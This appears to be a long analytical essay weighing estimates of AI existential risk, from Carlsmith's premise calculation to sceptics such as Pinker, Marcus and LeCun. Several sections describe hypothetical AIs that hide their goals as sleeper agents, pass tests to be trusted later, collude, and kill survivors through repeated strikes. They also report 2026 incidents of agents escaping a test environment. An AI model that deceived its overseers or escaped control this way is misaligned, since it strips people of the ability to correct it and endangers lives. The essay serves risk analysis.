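Many people who worry about AI put the risk well below MIRI's 90%. They accept that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, but doubt that every step towards that outcome is as likely as Yudkowsky and Soares think. Scott Alexander collected some of their estimates in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). The philosopher Will MacAskill gave 3%, the median machine learning researcher in one survey 5–10%, Christiano 10–20%, and the average person working on alignment about 30%. Alexander's own figure was about 33%, though he admitted it fluctuated more than he could justify.

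### Will weaker systems help first?

Alexander grants the doomers that an AI could pursue a single inhuman goal and be clever enough to invent a weapon that kills everyone. But he thinks AIs only as clever as Einstein should exist first, perhaps a decade earlier. The dangerous AI would have to invent its weapon alone and in secret, while people who would switch it off were watching, which Einstein could not have done.

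People could probably get useful work out of these intermediate AIs even if their alignment was imperfect. Developers could have millions of them work on alignment, with all the computing power and experiments they needed. Other copies could prepare defences, such as a vaccine for a pathogen that a hostile AI might later use. The AIs' failures would also show researchers what goes wrong, or frighten governments into slowing down. Alexander thinks this help will probably arrive before the danger.

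The pessimists he argued with replied that the helpers might be sleeper agents. Suppose developers train an AI to make cake, but it really wants a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this desire 94%, and a strange crystal satisfies it 99.9%. If the AI is clever, it will keep baking until nobody can stop it from making crystals. An AI like this would give its developers a convincing but wrong solution to alignment. It would also give no warning, because it would gain nothing by failing openly.

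Much then depends on how intelligent AIs are when they become coherent enough to hold one long-term goal and hide it. Alexander expects us to die if that happens at around the level of a human genius, and to muddle through if it happens only far above that level. He also doubts that hidden AIs would side with each other. The cake-maker could plot with a steak-maker that secretly wants protein crystals, but it could equally betray it to humans in return for sugar. A large conspiracy would need a lot of communication, which people might intercept. Yudkowsky fears that superintelligences could make binding commitments to each other without communicating at all. Alexander agrees that this would be very bad, but he expects AIs to be good at alignment research before they can make such commitments.

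Even untrustworthy helpers would be useful if people could check their work. A high-school student can confirm that calculus gives the right answers, though it took Newton to invent it. But a friend of Alexander's pointed out that Newton's theory of gravity passed everyone's checks until Einstein found the flaw. Some alignment work should be easier to check than a theory of gravity, since researchers could test a proposed method for reading an AI's goals on many AIs.

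The time available for all this depends partly on which weapons an AI could develop. An AI that killed everyone with a pandemic would soon run out of electricity, because nobody would be left to run the power stations. It would first have to wait until robots ran the economy or invent self-replicating nanomachines, which some scientists think are impossible. If nanomachines are easy to invent, the period in which weaker AIs can help will be short.

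### Carlsmith's six premises

Alexander's 33% is an overall judgement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2021) instead broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science or hacking), make plans to achieve objectives, and understand how power over people would help those plans. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave his own rough probabilities for the same premises.

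| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Running product | Soares | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 90% | 76.5% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 95% | 72.7% |
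| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% | 69.0% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 69.0% |

Carlsmith's total is lowered most by the two premises to which he assigns 40%. On the third premise, he agrees with MIRI that it would be very hard to build a capable AI that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need an AI that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. He thinks that just selecting strongly against visible power-seeking in training may help a lot. Tests should also reveal many of the remaining problems unless the AI deceives the testers. To do that, it would have to care about being deployed and avoid detection by people looking for deception.

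The other 40% reflects the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. Carlsmith thinks people might respond to the damage by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing on bans before they lose control. Soares replied that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also end human control, or would be close to being able to. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. For example, he predicted that Covid-19, which cost about ten trillion dollars, would not even lead people to end gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

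Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but he pointed to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, much smaller disasters that helped turn countries against nuclear power. He thought that if an AI tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people, governments would ban research and perhaps threaten to bomb large computing clusters. Soares conceded that this might be enough, but doubted that an AI's abilities would ever fall within such a narrow range. The nuclear and Covid examples suggest opposite conclusions, and neither involved a technology that promised its owners profits like those from AI.

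Carlsmith's later post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) argued that the classic case for catastrophe relies heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and by many routes, since a difficult takeover may not be worth attempting. The philosopher David Thorstad also questions the mathematics behind the fourth premise. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems used to argue that agents with many different goals will seek power. Soares co-wrote one of these results in 2015.

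Small changes in the probability of each premise make a big difference to the overall probability. If all six premises are 90% likely, the overall probability is 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 80% each it falls to 26%, and at 70% to 12%. So a person can think every premise is very likely and still barely count as a doomer. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%.

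He also called his figure a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two, since a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Greater confidence that people will build these systems can explain an increase of about that size, because setting the first two premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged raises the total from 5.1% to 9.9%. A much higher estimate also requires more pessimism about alignment or about how people would respond to its failures.

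### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Soares objected mainly to the method. People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each premise a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives about 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Soares and others at MIRI call this the multi-stage fallacy, and he suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from it.

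There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself, provided that each probability really does take the earlier premises as given. The trouble is that people find this hard to imagine. Suppose that four things must go wrong for humanity to lose control. Alignment is either hard, in which case each goes wrong with a probability of 90%, or easy, in which case each goes wrong with a probability of 10%, and we think the two cases equally likely. Taken alone, each thing has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying four of these gives about 6%. But if the first goes wrong, alignment is probably hard, so the chance that the second goes wrong rises to 82%. The correct total is

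½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%.

Carlsmith knew of this danger. In an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent. Soares's numbers gave 77% for the three-premise version and 69% for the six-premise one, so the longer version lowered his answer, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

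Soares also thinks there are many routes to ruin and few to survival. He illustrated this by reversing Carlsmith's argument and listing conditions for survival instead of catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers approach the problem seriously and competently. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival, while the same modest-looking method gave Carlsmith 95%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly criticizes Carlsmith for asking how people might avoid a catastrophe instead of how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

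Carlsmith replied that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you does call for multiplying the probabilities of each event. He thinks AI catastrophe also has at least a few separate requirements, because people have to build the AI, fail to align it, and then fail to contain it. Survival doesn't clearly require all three items on Soares's list. For example, humanity might have only ten years but survive because alignment turns out to be easy.

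Carlsmith seems right about the list, but Soares's objection still gives us a reason to distrust a low product and to look for a common cause that would make several steps go wrong together. Carlsmith suggested a few candidates, including very fast progress and general incompetence in governments and companies. Without an argument that one of these is likely, the objection doesn't show that the risk is high.

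### Christiano, Hinton and Bengio

Christiano now worries most about very fast progress. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

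Christiano starts with the prospect of AI that can do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement would then supply more and better artificial researchers to make the next one. He finds the evidence very uncertain, but thinks it suggests that this loop may be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the near-decade since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano takes recent incidents as evidence that this danger is no longer just theoretical.

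Christiano's figures imply a hazard of 4% in the first year and about 6% in each of the next two years. That is close to the 6.7% a year you get by spreading Soares's estimate evenly over a decade, though Christiano's figure is for loss of control, after which he says most people "could" die.

An intelligence explosion would also shorten the stage that Alexander's optimism depends on. AIs that automate AI research could speed up alignment research too, so progress on alignment would not depend only on calendar time. But alignment work that humans have to check will speed up less than work that a computer can score.

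Hinton arrives at his estimate differently. He has argued since 2023 that digital intelligence has a basic advantage over biological intelligence, because many copies of a network can learn from different data and pool what they have learned, while people pass on knowledge slowly through language. He also says there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He bases his independent estimate of over 50% on these arguments, then lowers it to allow for other people's views. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Giving weight to other informed people's views is sensible, but if they have also adjusted their estimates towards one another's, Hinton will count some opinions several times.

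Bengio argues that nobody knows how to rule out a catastrophe and that this is a reason for caution. He puts less emphasis on estimating a probability. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. If such a system could do most of what people want from AI, they would have less reason to build the planning systems in Carlsmith's second premise.

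### Misuse and gradual loss of influence

Carlsmith's calculation leaves out harm from people who use obedient AI to do terrible things and from misaligned AI that doesn't seek power. A person can therefore accept his 5% and still put the total risk from AI much higher. Christiano's earlier estimates show how much the wider categories can add. Longterm Wiki reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future at roughly 50%.

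People could also lose influence gradually, without any AI rebelling. A co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" describes both this path and a sudden takeover in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), and thinks that disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. Governments have always needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed workers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI does the work and the fighting, that power could disappear even if every AI does what its owner asks. Alignment would not solve this problem, because the owners would be competing with one another and those who kept people in charge might fall behind.

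A slow decline gives people time to object, and they would start with votes, property and legal protections. The worry is that each step would benefit them, for example through cheaper services, and they would notice the combined loss only when they had little left to bargain with.

Measures against one of these dangers can increase another. To prevent misuse or a takeover, governments might restrict the best models to trusted organisations and keep research secret. That would help a small group concentrate power, and the natural remedy is to distribute AI widely and make its use more transparent. The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes this conflict and concludes that neither extreme is likely to end well.

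### Why some want a halt and others join the companies

A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely.

Carlsmith agrees with much of this and works at Anthropic, where he was hired to help design the character of its AI, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, that nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that the benefits don't currently justify building it. He also supports the right kind of global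 prohibition, but he had not signed the Statement because he was unsure what public support it should require.

These positions are consistent if the race will continue with or without him. TechSpot (2026) quotes Coxon's description of his former colleagues at Anthropic, who "believe no one else will act responsibly" and therefore feel that they must do it themselves. On this view, the choice depends on how much difference a person can make in each place. Suppose that the risk is 10% if the race continues and 1% if there is an effective halt. A campaigner who raises the chance of a halt by one in a million lowers the overall risk by 0.09 in a million. A researcher who makes the race safer by one-millionth of its present risk lowers it by 0.1 in a million, which is almost the same. If both risks were twice as high, both benefits would double. A person's p(doom) therefore doesn't settle which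 to choose, and two people who agree on 10% may choose differently only because they disagree about whether a halt is achievable. The researcher can also increase the risk by helping the company go faster or making the race look respectable.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop once an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he were only unsure about its intentions, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or people might laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on. This is a reasonable test, but if every company applies it and expects the others to carry on, none will stop.

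The people who apply the test may also have a lot of money at stake. Commenters on Carlsmith's post asked why he would accept shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that dropping out of the race could cost employees a great deal. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and family, and to reconsider later. Others in the discussion thought that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing might distort a person's judgement more than owning shares does.

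Christiano chose an oversight role, joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and its Safety and Security Committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He doesn't think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he believes this will take coordination between countries. But he thinks a leading developer can do a good deal alone, such as slowing down when necessary and publishing evidence about its risks. He says his joining does not endorse OpenAI's safety practices, and he asks outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

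## The case that superintelligence is distant, limited or unable to wipe out humanity

Soares, Carlsmith and Christiano disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but all three take seriously the prospect of machines that are far smarter than people and could defeat them. Sceptics doubt that such machines are coming soon, that the idea of them makes sense, or that they could kill everyone. These doubts are largely independent, so a sceptic can give up one and keep the rest.

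### Is intelligence a quantity?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued against AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates reward "zingers and gotchas". He stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are preposterous and offered four arguments. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

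Pinker first argues that doomers treat intelligence as an amount of power. They place animals, dull people, clever people and AI on a single scale, then extend it to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that however clever it is, it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

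Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to treating intelligence as a position on a single line. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That makes sense only if intelligence comes in equal units, as length does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. But children of those ages differ in many ways, and nobody has shown that the differences lie along one dimension.

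The point about observation is stronger, because in some systems even excellent data help only a little. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If the error starts at *e* and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches *E*, the forecast is useful for

*T* = 2 log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a forecast by only about 20 days. If wars and economies are similarly unstable, a superintelligence might predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.

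Alexander replies that his argument does not require an omniscient machine. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will surpass people. He agrees that improvement will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to think this will happen just below the human level.

He doesn't need a single scale either. Suppose we score an AI separately on programming, biology, persuasion and other skills, with no common unit. If it far exceeds the best humans on nearly every skill, it is a superintelligence by the usual definition, however we weight the scores. The question is whether all the scores will rise far enough. An article from the University of Sydney points out that today's AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks but is hopeless at others that any child can do.

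Alexander expects the scores to rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cites studies that found something similar in rats, in primates and across species. He adds that the AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because he compares models across generations, and any two things that improve over time will be correlated. Car brakes and car radios both improved during the twentieth century without any general factor of car quality. His better evidence is that models often gain skills that nobody specifically tried to teach them.

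Limits on prediction apply to a superintelligence, but also to its human opponents. Engineers also get around these limits by making things that don't depend on exact forecasts, such as a bridge that can withstand any storm, whenever it comes. So Pinker gives a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI plans every move years ahead, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could beat us.

### Pinker's record

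Alexander also accuses Pinker of doubting AI progress at each stage and being wrong each time. He traces the doubts to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 they both took part in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple arithmetic, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Pinker guessed that bigger models would still make such mistakes. Alexander expected them to stop, and GPT-4 could do the sum.

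In 2023 Pinker observed that AI then couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would "improve exponentially". Alexander contrasts this with an unreleased OpenAI model that, he says, recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The result is OpenAI's own claim, but Alexander's criticism of Pinker doesn't depend on it.

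Pinker has conceded part of this, admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the open letter. His wrong predictions are a reason to distrust his next prediction about where progress will stop. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that knowledge requires observation, since that claim never implied that GPT-4 would be unable to add two and one.

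### Intelligence without ambition

In his letter, Pinker also accuses doomers of confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He criticises the idea of the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He argues that people are both clever and ambitious because natural selection produced both traits in a competitive species, but an engineer who builds a clever machine doesn't need to make it ambitious.

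This is a good answer to films in which robots resent their masters. But commenters on the forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker argues against an "alpha-male lust for domination" and overlooks instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a machine to enjoy power. To answer the commenters, Pinker would have to show that AIs won't pursue long-term goals single-mindedly, or that developers can give AIs goals that don't conflict with ours.

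In *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argued that the paperclip story is self-defeating. People clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not put it in charge of the world without testing it, and an AI clever enough to take over would not misunderstand a simple instruction. The point about misunderstanding doesn't address the modern worry that an AI would understand what its developers wanted and not care. The point about testing is better, though the usual reply is that an AI could pass the tests in order to be trusted later. Pinker himself has since weakened that point by saying he did not foresee how recklessly companies would release their products.

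He also objects more generally to how doomers reason. In a statement in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that they start from a few assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". Carlsmith's low overall estimate supports him, though Soares's objection to multiplying premises also applies here.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander, who put the chance of extinction at 20% in June 2026, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) has them agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

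### AI as a normal technology

An AI could become very capable and still change the world slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a separate species. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Narayanan and Kapoor did not claim AI was boring or unimportant.

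In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan distinguishes three stages that people often confuse: the invention of a method, such as the large language model; the development of products that use it, such as an AI code editor; and the spread of those products. Each stage has its own delays. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.

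A test score measures an AI method, so it may be a poor guide to the later stages, when companies turn the method into products and people start to use them. A model can pass a bar exam, but lawyers spend hardly any of their time answering exam questions. In fields such as medicine, where errors can kill, companies also have to show that a product is safe before anyone will rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt a takeover because they think human power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence, according to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider the concept of "superintelligence" incoherent because it conflates capability with power. In their view, AI tools make people more powerful too, and people can control AI in many ways that don't require perfect alignment. These include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program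 access only to what it needs for its task.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes nearly all of this, including the slow spread of AI, the "speed limits" on progress and the claim that control is enough without alignment. The group also produced "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. One problem with the comparison to electricity is that factories had to reorganise around motors, whereas a capable enough AI could use the email, software and instructions that a company already gives its human staff.

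A more serious problem is that an intelligence explosion wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt anything. It could happen inside an AI company, whose staff adopt new models quickly and want to automate their own research. Some of that research might still resist automation. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then the whole becomes faster by a factor of

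1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI did 90% of research work a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about nine times faster, because the remaining 10% would take up most of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that bottlenecks matter. But at that speed, a decade of research would still take only about thirteen months. Their argument holds only if the bottlenecks are much tighter than this, or stay in place while AI companies work to remove them.

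Narayanan and Kapoor defended their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion to the essay, after interest in that view rose with the release of GPT-5. They found it strange that a single product could change anyone's mind about where AI is heading. They have a point, because one model, whether disappointing or impressive, is weak evidence about the next decade. But a long run of impressive models would be stronger evidence, and a forecast that no such run could change would be of little use.

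It is also unclear how much the word "normal" rules out. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. The writer doubts that "normal" is the right word for such a technology. People who routinely defer to AI on big decisions may have lost much of their control in practice, even though they formally keep it.

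Some sceptics apply similar reasoning to the security incidents of 2026. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) treats an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as an ordinary danger, which he thinks the labs make worse by fixating on the arrival of a godlike AI. In another incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Sydney article blames OpenAI's "gross failure of security governance". That explanation may well be right, but it also counts against relying on control. If a leading developer neglects ordinary security, we can't assume that companies will apply the precautions on Narayanan and Kapoor's list.

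### Gary Marcus and the missing ingredient

Marcus thinks companies can't reach superintelligence by making today's language models bigger. But Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Marcus has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks are good at handling cases similar to their training data but don't reliably learn abstract rules that they can apply to anything. A child who understands addition can add two numbers she has never seen together, while a network may have learned a patchwork of tricks that works for most familiar sums and then fails without warning. Marcus also thinks that language models lack a stable "world model", an explicit record of which things exist and what is true of them. He thinks this is why they make up facts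 and sometimes play illegal moves in chess even though they can recite the rules.

One of Marcus's favourite examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, and the same simple procedure works for any number. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that "reasoning" models, which write out their working before answering, solved small towers, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight discs, or 255 moves. Marcus saw this as strong support for his view, because ordinary computer programs had been solving the puzzle since the 1950s.

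A model can solve much larger towers by writing a short program and running it. Marcus could reply that this proves his point. He has long recommended "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and a language model that runs code is arguably one of them. But if companies can add the missing part by giving a model a programming tool, its absence won't delay them for long, which makes his theory much less reassuring.

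Marcus's record has a similar weakness to Pinker's, since he used the trophy problem as an example and bigger models solved it. But models could keep failing in the same general way even as they overcome each particular failure, because companies can train them on whatever examples people have complained about. A fair test of his claim needs problems that differ from anything in the training data, and outsiders often don't know what those data contain.

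Marcus thinks machines could reach general intelligence, but only with new ideas. He also thinks present AI can do harm. He signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he has long campaigned for regulation. LeCun shares Marcus's view that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. If they are right, researchers still have to find the new ideas, which could happen next year or in fifty years.

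### Killing everyone is hard

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, finds the worse of the two endings of "AI 2027" hard to take seriously. In that ending, a superintelligence waits until people think they have solved alignment, cures most diseases and ends poverty, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, with drones hunting down the survivors.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. An attack that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 survivors, some on remote islands and others at sea or in shelters.

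In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined what nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate would each physically require, and how people might respond. They concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, but they could not rule it out. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, deceive people or win their help, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it.

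Earlier sceptics had also stressed this last requirement. In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that an AI that killed us would soon stop running, because AI depends on people for its power and hardware. This is a good argument about the AI of 2023, but it will no longer hold once robots can run the power stations and chip factories.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws on environmental forecasts of catastrophe to argue that people should examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the numbers. It predicts that new risks will look much like old ones, with remedies readily available. It also warns that software doesn't need a will of its own to do terrible damage.

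The physical argument depends partly on whether an attacker can strike more than once. Suppose that 100 isolated groups of people could each keep humanity going, and that an attack has a 95% chance of killing each group. If their fates are independent, the attack kills all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But suppose that the attacker strikes three times, with the same 95% chance against each surviving group every time. Then each group survives with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and the chance that every group dies rises to about 99%.

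So dispersal protects people well against a single disaster but badly against an enemy that keeps looking for them. A pandemic doesn't search for people who escaped it, but a superintelligence that controlled the world's industry could. It might not have to, because according to MIRI the waste heat from its factories could make the planet uninhabitable.

The physical argument is therefore most convincing before an AI has taken over, when the AI must act with few resources against people who can fight back. It also does not rule out existential catastrophes that leave people alive.

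### If superintelligence arrived anyway

Marcus's argument would then give no reason for reassurance. Even if he was right that companies needed a new ingredient, they would have found it. Pinker's claim that intelligence has no single scale would also matter little, because the machine would already exceed us at nearly everything. His claim that knowledge needs observation would still apply, since even a superintelligence would have to run some experiments, and people might notice them.

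Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still partly hold. Hospitals and governments might still adopt the technology slowly, which would give people some time before the economy depended on it. But slow adoption would protect people only from an AI that needed their permission to act. The argument that extinction is physically difficult would hold up best, because it doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. But researchers can study only the routes to extinction that people have thought of, and a superintelligence might find others.

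Some sceptics already rely on arguments of this kind. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has suggested that AGI may already be here. Yet in Mounk's interview with him, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he put extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow and deciding to wipe us out. The comparison is strained, since people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI and nobody is working to bring aliens here. But his view doesn't depend on AI progress stopping.

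Two sceptics with the same low p(doom) can respond very differently to the same news. Suppose that both put the chance of extinction within ten years at 4%. The first thinks superintelligence is only 5% likely to arrive in that time but 80% likely to kill everyone if it does, while the second thinks it is 80% likely to arrive but only 5% likely to kill everyone. If a company built a superintelligence tomorrow, the first sceptic's estimate would rise to 80% and the second's to 5%.

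## The case that superintelligence can be made safe and is worth building

Yann LeCun doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, but he is trying to build AI that will, and he expects people to stay in control of it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) notes that LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. He told her that he doesn't worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

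### LeCun's route to human-level AI

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He thinks predicting the next word works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics but badly for the physical world.

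His favourite evidence is that robots and cars still lag behind children and teenagers. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He made the same comparison in November after Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

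The gap is real but less reassuring than it sounds. LeCun exempts coding and mathematics from his criticism, and AI research consists largely of both, so even a system that can't drive might help to invent AI with that ability.

AMI Labs is developing "world models" instead. A world model takes the present state of the world and an action that the system is considering, and predicts the state that would follow. The system can then compare the predicted results of many actions and choose the best. LeCun thinks safety requires this ability, because a machine that can't foresee what its actions will do can't reliably avoid doing harm. In a design he calls objective-driven AI, the machine also has built-in guardrails. It looks for the sequence of actions that minimises a cost *C*, which measures how far it is from completing its task, on the condition that

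*G*(*s*) ≤ 0

for every state *s* that it expects to pass through, where *G* is a score that becomes positive when a state is unsafe. A language model that refuses a dangerous request has picked up a habit from examples. A machine of LeCun's kind would rule out the dangerous plan before acting.

This would be a real advantage, but somebody has to write *G*, which is the problem of outer alignment. If *G* is supposed to forbid injuring people, it must detect injury in any situation that a very inventive planner might bring about, including those nobody has thought of. LeCun's machine would also be the kind of planner that Carlsmith's argument is about. If his company succeeds in building it, his doubts about language models will no longer be a reason for calm, and safety will depend entirely on the guardrails.

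### Would a machine want to rule?

Like Pinker, LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence is a means of achieving goals and no more creates a drive for domination than horns do. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. AI never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun concluded that it has no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give it.

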